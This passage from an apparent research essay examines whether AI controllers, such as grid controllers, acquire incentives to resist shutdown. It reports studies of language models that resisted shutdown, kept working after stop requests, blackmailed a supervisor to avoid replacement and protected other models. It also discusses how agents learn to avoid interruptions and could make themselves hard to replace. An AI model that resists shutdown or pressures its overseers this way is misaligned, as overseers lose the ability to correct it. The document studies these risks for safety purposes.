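Finally, a training run has to last long enough to include an action's benefit. If it takes a year of recommendations to get the company to retire its fallback, and each training run lasts a month, every run ends before the benefit arrives and the effort only lowers the reward. Discounting can make a benefit negligible after a much shorter delay. Grid simulators often move in five-minute steps, and with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a dollar saved at the same time tomorrow counts for less than 6 cents.

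### Controllers on simulated grids

Much of the evidence about specialised controllers comes from the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French grid operator RTE and its partners held from 2019 to 2023. Contestants trained agents to keep a simulated grid running. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, in which each scenario lasted a week. An agent could rearrange the connections inside substations, which cost little, or change the output of power stations, which was expensive. It had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. In one of the two tracks, a simulated opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines.

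The organisers scored operating costs on a scale where an immediate blackout got −100, an agent that never acted got 0, finishing the week got 80, and cutting costs by a further 20% got 100. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59 and 51 over 24 test weeks. Both averages are below 80, so even the winner's grid must have collapsed in some weeks.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on running a grid for a month. Their reward adds points for each step the grid stays up, adds or subtracts points according to the lines' spare capacity, and subtracts costs and energy losses. On a network with 14 substations, a PPO agent kept the power on for 99% of the month, helped by a rule that kept it from acting while every line was below 95% of its capacity. On networks with 36 and 118 substations, no agent in the main results lasted 30% of the month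 on average.

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a program modelled on the game-playing system AlphaZero, which searches simulated futures before it acts. It kept the 14-substation grid up for 98.43% of a 28-day run, compared with 10.5% when no action was taken. Of the six rewards they compared, the best gave 1 point for every step the grid was up and nothing once it failed. A reward for keeping energy losses low, which is close to an efficiency-only objective, kept the grid up for about 83% of the run, although the program trained more slowly with it and hadn't finished when time ran out.

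The winning reward, known in the literature as a "survival" reward, is for the grid's survival, not the agent's. In the simulator, the run ends when the grid collapses, so the agent survives only as long as the grid does. During training, the agent never encounters a grid that keeps running under someone else's control.

Zetto and colleagues' agent also acts more directly on its incentive than a trained PPO policy does. A PPO policy can act without computing a score, but this agent simulates what could follow from different actions and picks the one that keeps the grid running longest. The simulations include only lines, generators and customers' demand, so the agent can't plan around an operator.

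None of these agents could affect its own shutdown. The 2022 contest only let agents connect or disconnect lines, rearrange substations, change generator output, and charge or discharge batteries. A run stopped when time ran out or the grid failed to meet demand. Nobody tried to switch the agents off, so their good behaviour and lack of resistance in the simulator are not evidence that they would accept a shutdown, or evidence against instrumental convergence.

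The 2021 contest added a human operator. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how agents could send an alarm in advance when they had low confidence in their proposed actions. Each alarm used up part of a budget that represented the operator's limited attention. The agent therefore had some influence over how closely a person watched it, though deciding when to call for help is very different from preventing someone from intervening.

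### Learning rules and interruptions

A detail of a simple agent's learning rule can affect whether it learns to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. A trip outside therefore earns at most 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

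Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the agent moves to a new state s′, both methods shift that estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

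An interruption here is an override, in which a person's choice of action temporarily replaces the agent's. Suppose the controller's best next action is worth 100, but an operator forces it to take one worth 40. If the immediate reward r is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, Sarsa's target is 36, while Q-learning's is still 90. After enough overrides, a Sarsa controller learns a lower value for actions that lead to this state, so it steers away from it. A Q-learning controller doesn't, because its target uses the value of the best next action even when the operator forces a different one.

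An agent that correctly accounts for interruptions can have reason to avoid them. In another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn 1 point per step where people may override it, or 0.9 where nobody does. With γ at 0.5 and no overrides, the totals are 2 and 1.8. If people override the agent at least half the time, the first total falls below 1.75, so the agent does better where nobody interferes. A grid controller in the same position might choose a slightly less efficient way of running the grid because the control room intervened less often.

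Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again, and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property. The proof requires some randomness in the interruptions, so that the agent still explores, and it requires every state to be reachable from every other. A permanent shutdown violates the second condition because the controller can't leave the off state. If shutdown is an ordinary event in the simulator and the fallback's losses still count against the controller afterwards, a Q-learning controller will learn about those losses like any others. It could therefore learn to avoid a permanent shutdown even if it is indifferent to an operator taking over for an afternoon.

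A year later, researchers at DeepMind tested the difference in a small game, one of several in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent moves around a board of squares, losing a point for every step and gaining 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a square that, half the time, traps the agent until the run ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by pressing a button elsewhere on the board, but that requires a detour.

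According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12. The direct route earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −29. The detour always earns 38. The agent therefore has an incentive of 67 points to disable the interruption, which is more than the game's highest possible score of 42.

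Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the same board with this reward, and the agents learned opposite behaviours. A2C, which evaluates actions by the results of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, took the direct route. Rainbow's result also depended on a slight change that Leike and colleagues had to make to their code, so that when the interruption overrode the agent's chosen move, the agent learned from the move that happened instead.

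Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found similar variety among common learning algorithms. Some completely ignore such interventions, while others try to varying degrees to avoid the ones that lower their reward.

Many of the grid agents are trained with PPO, which, like A2C, learns from the results of its own policy. Leike and colleagues list policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, among those that aren't safely interruptible without modification. A PPO controller would probably learn to avoid interruptions if its simulator contained avoidable ones, but today's grid simulators don't contain any.

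In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao gave language models the off-switch game without telling them its aim or scoring. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went straight through the interruption square and came close to the maximum on the game's safety measure. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect, and when the interruption trapped it there, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Each run ended after 50 steps, so the direct route should average about −4 points. The model scored −1.6, while pressing the button would have earned it 38. It accepted the interruption because it didn't understand the game, and a more capable model might not make that mistake.

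### Language models that learn they will be shut down

Some early tests of language models were questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Later researchers put models into situations where they could act.

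Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad describes, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Resistance rates fell when the user told the models in advance to allow a shutdown. GPT-5's fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies mostly with one model, and that the results from the other twelve could equally be evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of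 the runs with explicit instructions, but without those instructions two other leading models usually kept working.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, had already looked for the cause in an earlier version of the test. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Schlatter's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time with no instruction about shutdown, and 84% of the time when the user told it to comply. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown came before the maths problems and explained what complying involved, it complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. Warning the models that a newer system would replace them made no difference.

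Some of Gemini's failures involved confusion about the message. In a third of its failures without an instruction about shutdown, its reasoning included the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. Failures were less common after an instruction to comply, but 89% of them included this reasoning.

But another of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiments fits the instrumental explanation just as well. When the shutdown message arrived after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time, as an agent should if it values staying on only as a means to finishing its task. Confusion and instrumental reasoning can also combine. Unclear instructions can leave the task as the model's main aim, and the model can then infer that a shutdown would interfere with it.

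The clearer instructions worked because the models prioritised them over the maths problems. This is reassuring about these models, since it suggests that they had no strong, independent drive to survive. It is less reassuring about an efficiency-only controller, whose score gives no weight to an operator's instructions.

Training to finish tasks is another possible explanation. Developers train models heavily on maths and programming, where an unfinished answer receives no reward. This could produce a habit of continuing to work that involves no reasoning about shutdown. Unlike a plan, such a habit might continue when finishing no longer served any purpose.

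The blackmail in Lynch and colleagues' (2025) scenario is harder to attribute to an unfinished task. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Lynch and colleagues also ran a version in which the models were given no goal and the emails said the replacement system had the same priorities and performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. As with the grid controller and its cheaper successor, an agent that valued its survival only as a means would have had reason to step aside if it believed the emails. Some of the models doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist. Others asserted that self-preservation was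 essential, or invented a rule that allowed it.

Imitation could account for part of this. Models are trained on human writing, which includes many stories where a secret affair, a deadline and a machine in danger lead to a threat. The scenario therefore shows that a model can do something very harmful when it faces replacement, but not that it did so by working out what its goal required.

### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

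Tests like these can be easy to recognise as tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by inserting stop requests into recordings of ordinary programming work. They used 150 recordings, 100 of agents solving standard test problems and 50 of real developers working with an AI system. They cut each recording at ten points, added one of six requests to stop, and had seven recent models respond, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator.

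Most models nearly always stopped. The failure rate was 0.8% on one set of test problems, 3.6% on another set, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. Other AI models acting as judges found the developers' sessions harder to recognise as tests, so the low rate there is unlikely to be only because the models behaved well when they thought they were being observed.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two sets of test problems without the signature check. In a further experiment, again without the check, they hid false stop requests in files that the models had to read. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

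| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

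Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of cases when it had no way to check the request, and never failed to stop when it could check. Much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. A grid controller needs that caution, because a false shutdown order could be an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped for the operator, but it also obeyed most of the false requests.

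Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. When another request said that the model's budget for processing text was nearly used up and told it to stop at once, the model wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

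These failures look like a tendency to finish the task. In all three settings, models failed least often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task. This doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, because a system reasoning that way would also have less reason to stay on once its task was gone. On one set of problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the recordings to 6.1% near the end, where models more often said they were nearly finished as their reason. But more than half the failures on those problems came with no stated reason, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real motive.

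A model could fail by doing very little. In most failures on the test problems, the model carried on with the next command. The commands didn't run, because the models were responding to recordings. The test measures whether a model stops when asked, and a model that carries on for one more step may be far from disabling a switch.

### Whose survival the models protect

*SurvAIval* (2026) found that agents resisting a change cited their own fate as the reason in 37% of cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. In one test, a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.

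That result suggests a motive for resisting shutdown that an efficiency-only controller wouldn't have. A language model running a grid might refuse to hand control to a poor fallback system because customers would lose power. Its engineers might approve, until they found it was wrong about the fallback. A controller that counted only costs would ignore the customers, and might refuse because handing over would cost a few dollars more.

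In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed. Instrumental reasoning explains this poorly unless the other model was useful for the task. The behaviour could come from human writing, in which people protect those they care about. The researchers also suggested that it could come from a general aversion to harming other agents.

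### Resources and long periods

The shutdown tests provide little evidence about whether agents seek resources. The closest result comes from *SurvAIval*, where agents resisted in 64% of runs when a plan to save money would have removed an ordinary tool, compared with 51% when the same kind of plan would have removed the agent itself. None of the agents defending a tool cited their own fate. A grid controller that objected to losing its batteries would be behaving similarly. But keeping equipment is a weaker sign of resource-seeking than trying to acquire more, and an employee might defend a useful tool for the same reason.

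Neither experiment shows an agent acquiring something because it would help with a separate goal. The key-collecting agent had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves, and Pan and colleagues' grid controllers used only the controls their designers had given them.

None of the experiments described here gives a system an efficiency-only objective, runs it for a long period and puts its own shutdown within its reach. Each has only some of these features:

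| Experiment | Objective | Length of a run | Could the agent affect its shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues' grid tasks | Keep the grid up, avoid overloads and costs | A month | No |
| Zetto and colleagues' loss reward | Lose little energy | 28 days | No |
| Off-switch game | Reach a goal quickly | 100 steps | Yes |
| Schlatter and colleagues' maths test | Solve the problems | One list of problems | Yes |
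| Biyani and colleagues' stop requests | Finish a programming task | A response to one request | Only by not stopping |

Researchers could build much of the missing test from existing grid simulators by adding an operator who occasionally hands the grid to a fallback for the rest of the month, and giving the agent one action that prevents the handover. If the agent is still scored after the handover and the fallback runs the grid just as cheaply, training should give it no reason to use that action. A PPO controller should learn to use the action if its savings stop counting at the handover, provided it tries the action often enough to discover the benefit.

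Even a clear result would apply most directly to small controllers that learn by trial and error. A language model could propose actions that nobody had included in a simulator, so engineers would have to test the finished system with its real tools, and for long enough that slow strategies could succeed.

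## How a grid comes to depend on its controller without the controller seeking it

A company can become unable to do without a controller that has never tried to make itself needed. Operational entanglement, with its very high shutdown cost, can arise in three ways:

- Planning: the controller predicts that people who depend on it will be less willing to switch it off, and makes them depend on it for that reason.
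- Selection: training or purchasing favours controllers that happen to be hard to replace.
- Delegation: people give the controller more to do because it does its work well.

Only planning is instrumental convergence in an agent, because only a planning controller pursues dependence as a means to its goal. It can have a strong incentive to do so, because under some scoring rules making the grid dependent gains it most of the score that disabling the switch would. Selection and delegation can also produce a grid with a switch that nobody dares to use, even if the controller has no goals.

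### Controllers that happen to be hard to replace

Suppose two controllers, Open and Closed, run a grid equally cheaply. A company can replace Open in a month, because Open stores its settings in a common format. Replacing Closed takes two years, because engineers have to rebuild the settings by hand. At first, half the companies use each controller. Every year, 20% of the companies with Open and 2% of those with Closed look for a new controller, and they are equally likely to pick either one. After ten years Closed has 78% of the market, and its share eventually settles at about 91%. Neither controller did anything to bring this about, and Closed's developers may have chosen their format only to save a week of work.

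Selection can also happen during training. In a simulator, an operator might sometimes take over from the controller, but do so less often when the battery schedule is too complicated to follow. If takeovers lower the reward, trial-and-reward training can reinforce complicated schedules. The trained controller may then make complicated schedules out of habit, without representing operators at all. This can look like pursuing an instrumental goal, but the habit may continue where it no longer reduces takeovers. Today's grid simulators don't include such an operator, so this is only a possibility.

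### A series of sensible savings

Delegation needs only a controller that works and a company that wants to save money. In the invented city, running the grid costs $32,000 an hour with the controller and would cost $34,000 with the fallback, so the cost of shutting the controller down starts at $2,000 an hour.

The company lets the controller run half a million home batteries as well. Charging them when power is cheap saves another $1,000 an hour. The fallback can't coordinate so many devices, so switching the controller off would now cost $3,000 an hour.

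Next, the company trims its safety margin. The gas plant has been keeping 600 megawatts in reserve in case the hydro line fails, and keeping each megawatt ready adds, say, $2 an hour to the company's costs. The controller can draw 300 megawatts from the batteries within seconds, so the company halves the gas reserve and saves $600 an hour. While the controller is on, the city is as safe as before. With the fallback in charge, losing the line would leave the city 300 megawatts short and black it out. If the line has a 1-in-2,000 chance of failing in any hour and a blackout costs customers $20 million, switching the controller off now adds an expected $10,000 an hour in blackout costs. Here people remove the margin for sound engineering reasons, whereas Pan and colleagues' cost-cutting controller used up its grid's safety margins by itself.

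The operators then stop practising, because drills interrupt a system that works. This saves $100 an hour, but running the city with the fallback would now cost $36,000 an hour, because the operators have become slower and more cautious. Finally, the company retires the old software and lets go of the last people who can run the grid by hand, which saves $300 an hour. If the company then switched off the controller, the city would have no power until engineers improvised a replacement. At $5,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers go without, the outage would cost $5 million an hour.

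| Decision | Saving per hour | Shutdown cost per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | $2,000 |
| The controller runs the home batteries | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| The company halves the gas reserve | $600 | $13,000 |
| The operators stop practising | $100 | $15,000 |
| The company retires the fallback | $300 | $5 million |

The company now saves $2,000 an hour, or about $17.5 million a year, and shutting the controller down costs 2,500 times as much as before. Nobody has changed the shutdown switch, and the controller may not have recommended any of these changes.

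Most of the decisions are easy to defend. Halving the reserve saves about $5.3 million a year, and the extra risk would cost only $100,000 even if the company expected to have the controller off for ten hours a year. Retiring the fallback saves $2.6 million a year, but this is worthwhile only if the company expects to need it for less than about half an hour a year. After ten years without a shutdown, managers could easily expect that. They would be reasoning much like AIXI, whose estimate of its own chance of dying falls the longer it survives. Their estimate also leaves out the main purpose of a shutdown path, which is to protect people if they find a reason to distrust the controller. Managers can learn little about how likely that is from a long record of cheap power.

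### How operators lose the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the loss of practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers can't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

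Monitoring an automated system doesn't maintain the skills needed to take over from it. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills fade without use, and that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An expert who has only monitored a plant for years may be a beginner again when they have to take control. The operators of early automated plants had learned the work by hand, but she warned that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

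Operators also need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators don't have that much time when a grid is failing. They also can't easily build the picture by watching, because people can't stay alert for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. A good automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

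The problem gets worse as the controller becomes more reliable, because operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose five crews share the shifts in the invented city, and someone has to take over from the controller twice a year. Each crew does so about once every two and a half years. If engineers make the controller ten times more reliable, the gap grows to 25 years, and an operator might take over once in a career. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Managers will find that investment hardest to justify after years without a failure.

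More recent work on AI describes the same problem. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says that operators who become passive supervisors lose the awareness they need to notice anomalies, challenge the AI's output or step in effectively. Such a crew may not recognise that it should switch the controller off, let alone be able to run the grid afterwards. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, which found that people working with AI can lose knowledge that the AI lacks. The study wasn't about grids, but grid operators have plenty of such knowledge. For example, an operator may know that a certain breaker sticks in frost, although no sensor records it. If nobody has to use or pass on this knowledge, a retrained crew may have to discover it again.

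*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that reliable automation can justify losing a narrow skill, but that language models aren't reliable enough across the many skills they could weaken. Few people would want grid engineers to practise power-flow calculations by hand. But reliability protects people only against the controller failing at its task. They may also want to switch off a controller that succeeds at the wrong task, such as one that keeps costs low by cutting off customers.

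A company can lose its manual fallback at the design stage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that AI-run industrial control systems may come without human interfaces, just as self-driving cars may come without steering wheels. A substation built this way would have no manual mode. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, uses the term lock-in for a past choice that effectively rules out later alternatives. The invented city wasn't locked in when it halved its gas reserve, because it could have started paying for the reserve again, but a region that had built all its substations without manual controls might be.

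### Microgrids, New York and AI lock-in

In *Organising AI for safety* (2025), Gazos, Kahn and colleagues looked for weaknesses that AI controllers could bring to microgrids, small local grids that can run disconnected from the main grid. The team of sociologists and computer scientists reviewed research papers from 2015 to mid-2022 on using AI to forecast demand, detect faults and manage energy. They considered only AI trained for narrow tasks, so their findings don't depend on a controller planning for its own future.

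In the autonomous microgrids that researchers describe, the former operators help to design the system and choose its training data but no longer take part in daily operation. If one central controller manages all the energy, its failure stops the whole microgrid, whether it uses AI or conventional software. Combining several AI modules adds another danger because an error in one can spread to the others, for example from the forecasts to the energy manager that relies on them. A neural network also may not detect that conditions have moved beyond its training. When new solar panels change the grid, people have to retrain the models, so the company comes to depend on whoever can do that as well as on the controller.

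AI can also make a microgrid easier to run. Gazos and colleagues note that better forecasts give human operators more time to respond and more alternatives to consider. They recommend that designers provide a substitute for an important controller, such as a conventional program or a group of local controllers that can share its work. They also want a way to stop operations safely so that people can examine what happened. They explain how designers could build in dependence without meaning to, but not how often this happens, because theirs is a desk study with no measurements from working microgrids.

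On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports the order under a headline that calls it an audit and mentions the risk of "growing dependency". The order opens an inquiry, so this risk is a reason for investigating and not yet a finding. The regulators are also worried about invented output, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

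The uses Utility Dive describes include predicting outages, inspecting equipment, analysing drone images of vegetation and finding spare capacity for large new customers. None of them puts AI in charge of a grid. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that companies will have to report twice a year. Those reports could show whether AI's role is growing, but a list of uses doesn't measure how much a company would lose by shutting its AI down. To find that out, the company would have to run without the AI for a while, or simulate doing so, and record the losses.

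*Position*, a paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a related worry called "AI lock-in", in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills, become less able to function independently, and are vulnerable when the AI becomes unavailable or compromised. The paper argues that lock-in is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and that service disruptions or geopolitical conflicts could make its effects much worse. It is a position paper that reasons from scenarios, so it is better evidence that this mechanism is plausible than of how dependent today's grids are.

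AI lock-in is broader than operational entanglement, since it also covers someone who can no longer write without a chatbot. Kim and colleagues focus on people losing an AI system they want to keep, whereas the shutdown cost matters when people want to stop one. But the grid would have to manage without the controller in either case, so an accidental controller outage would give a company a good estimate of the shutdown cost.

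### From one grid to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seeking power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour. A state that depends on taxes from that labour has a reason to give its citizens a say. If AI did most of the work and the state lived on taxes from AI profits, that reason would largely disappear.

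Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder for people to vote for a correction. If the economy, the state and the culture all drifted away from what people want, people might be unable to influence outcomes or even secure what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent or event causing it.

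When people expect AI to take over a task, companies and workers invest less in learning to do it, even before the AI is ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it applies directly to control rooms. A student who expects software to run the grid in ten years has little reason to train as an operator, and the resulting shortage of operators becomes a reason to adopt the software.

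They also expect that decision-makers who resist pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who don't. Here selection acts on companies instead of controllers. It is probably weaker for grids than for most industries, because a grid company usually has a local monopoly and a regulator that limits its prices. If the company keeps an expensive fallback, its customers can't leave for a cheaper rival, and the regulator can let it recover the cost. But regulators also want to keep bills down, and a fallback that nobody has used for ten years is an obvious thing to cut.

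*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That loss of power could itself interrupt progress. AI needs electricity, and a few large blackouts caused by neglected fallbacks could turn voters and regulators against further automation. The feedback between wealth and politics might prevent such a correction, but nobody knows how strong that feedback would be. This is a serious objection to predicting permanent, worldwide disempowerment. It is a much weaker objection to predicting that a single grid will come to depend on its controller, because that doesn't require continued AI progress. In the invented city, the shutdown cost could rise 2,500-fold without any improvement in the controller's abilities.

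### Telling the routes apart

A record of the controller's growing scope can't show whether planning, selection or delegation caused the growth, because we would expect the same record from all three. Suppose an investigator starts by giving planning a 5% chance, selection 15% and delegation 80%, and thinks each would widen the controller's scope 90% of the time. When the scope does grow, the three probabilities stay the same. To change them, the investigator needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than another.

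A controller that sought to make the grid depend on it might sacrifice efficiency now to become harder to replace later. Suppose it can choose between a schedule that costs $32,000 an hour and that the operators could take over, and one that costs $32,100 an hour and needs adjusting every few seconds. The fact that operators have delegated scheduling to the controller gives it no reason to choose the more expensive schedule. Engineers could run ordinary power-flow software on the same data to find the cheapest schedule, then compare it with the one the controller chose. If the controller chose more expensive schedules only by mistake, those choices should be unrelated to how easily people could replace it.

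An investigator might expect to see a steady preference for the expensive schedule 60% of the time under planning, 30% under selection and 2% under delegation. Finding one would then raise the probability of planning from 5% to 33% and of selection from 15% to 49%, and lower that of delegation from 80% to 18%. But many ordinary decisions, such as charging a battery, also cost money now and save it later, so the investigator needs to check whether the later benefit would exist even if nobody could replace the controller.

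To tell planning from selection, engineers could run the controller in a simulation where it knows that nobody can replace it or switch it off before the run ends. A planner would have no reason to keep paying the extra $100 an hour, whereas a habit left over from training might well persist. The test isn't conclusive, because a controller that recognised the simulation might behave differently in it, and training might have tied the habit to signs that an operator was present.

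It also matters who decided on each expansion. Under delegation, the controller's reach grows only when people choose to extend it, so delegation can't explain a controller that opens the neighbour's switch with a stolen password. Approval by people doesn't rule out planning, though, because a controller that writes reports can influence what they approve. Engineers should therefore check its advice as well as its actions. If it estimates that the fallback would cost $40,000 an hour and a drill shows $34,000, the error favours keeping the controller. It may have had too little data about the fallback, but that would be a poor explanation for repeated errors in its own favour after several drills.

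Some of the evidence for selection comes from the controllers that people rejected. If these were as efficient as the ones people kept but easier to replace, selection is a more likely explanation for the grid's dependence. Checking this requires records of the rejected controllers, and companies have little reason to keep those records.

| Observation | Planning | Selection | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
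| Scope and shutdown cost grow | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The controller repeatedly pays more to be harder to replace | Likely if the price is low | Possible, as a habit | Unlikely |
| It stops paying when nobody can replace it | Expected | Less likely | Doesn't apply |
| Its reach grows without a human decision | Possible | Possible | No |
| Rejected controllers were as efficient but easier to replace | No special reason to expect it | Expected | No special reason to expect it |

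Most of these tests require detailed records of what the controller knew and did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Such a utility could document ten years of growth without knowing how it came about.

The explanations can also combine. A controller that seeks to become indispensable may not need to act if the company is already widening its scope and neglecting the fallback. Its best plan is then to keep running the grid well, just as a controller without that aim would. The difference might appear only when the company tried to rebuild the fallback, because the first controller would have a reason to delay the work or argue against it. To test this fairly, the company would have to exclude the cost of rebuilding from the controller's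 score. Otherwise, even a controller without that aim would object to spending $300 an hour on staff it didn't need.

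## Objectives and designs that weaken the incentive

A company that distrusts its controller can change what the score counts or limit what the controller can do. Either change might remove the controller's incentive to resist shutdown but not its incentive to widen its control. For example, if the score keeps counting after a shutdown and the fallback costs the same to run, the controller gains nothing by staying on. Controlling the neighbour's switch would still save $3,000 an hour while the controller runs.

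### A controller unsure of its objective

An efficiency-only controller has no uncertainty about what counts as good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The robot has one possible action, which it can take immediately or propose to the person, or it can switch itself off. If it proposes the action, it waits while the person, who knows whether the action would be good, either allows it or switches the robot off.

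Suppose the controller is considering sending more current through an old line tonight. It estimates a 70% chance that this would be worth $10,000 to the people it serves, and a 30% chance that it would do $20,000 of harm.

| Choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +$10,000 | −$20,000 | +$1,000 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the operator | +$10,000 | 0 | +$7,000 |

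A controller that is unsure whether its plan is harmful does best to wait for the operator's approval, because the operator stops the plan only if it is harmful. If U is the plan's unknown value, the expected value of waiting is the average of max(U, 0), which can't be lower than the average of U (acting at once) or zero (dropping the plan). Waiting has no such advantage for a controller that is certain the plan saves $10,000 and that nothing else matters. It gains nothing by letting an operator refuse, and it loses the savings if the operator does.

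The example also assumes that operators never make mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth $7,000 − $13,000e, which beats acting at once as long as e is below about 46%. But if the controller is 99% sure that the plan is good, waiting is better only if operators are wrong less than 2% of the time. So as the controller becomes more confident about what people want, operators have to be more reliable for it to keep deferring to them.

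In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Sven Neth (2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. First, it might not value learning. An agent that maximises expected value and updates its beliefs consistently never expects to lose by getting free information, but agents that treat risk differently may prefer to avoid it. Second, an agent that does value learning might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. An operator might stop a good plan because of a faulty alarm, or approve a bad one because they are tired. Engineers have to give the controller a model of how operators' decisions relate to what people want, and a controller with a bad model could ignore a sensible order.

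Uncertainty about its objective also gives the controller a reason to ask before taking over a neighbour's substation, since people might object. It has less reason to ask about steps that look useful whatever people want, such as getting more batteries or data. Instrumental convergence predicts these steps, so the uncertainty restrains expansion less than it restrains resistance to shutdown. Deferring to operators also takes time, so they can review a plan for tomorrow but not thousands of battery adjustments a minute.

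### Paying the controller to be switched off

Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined a method called utility indifference, which leaves the controller's objective alone but compensates it for a shutdown. When someone presses the button, the score becomes

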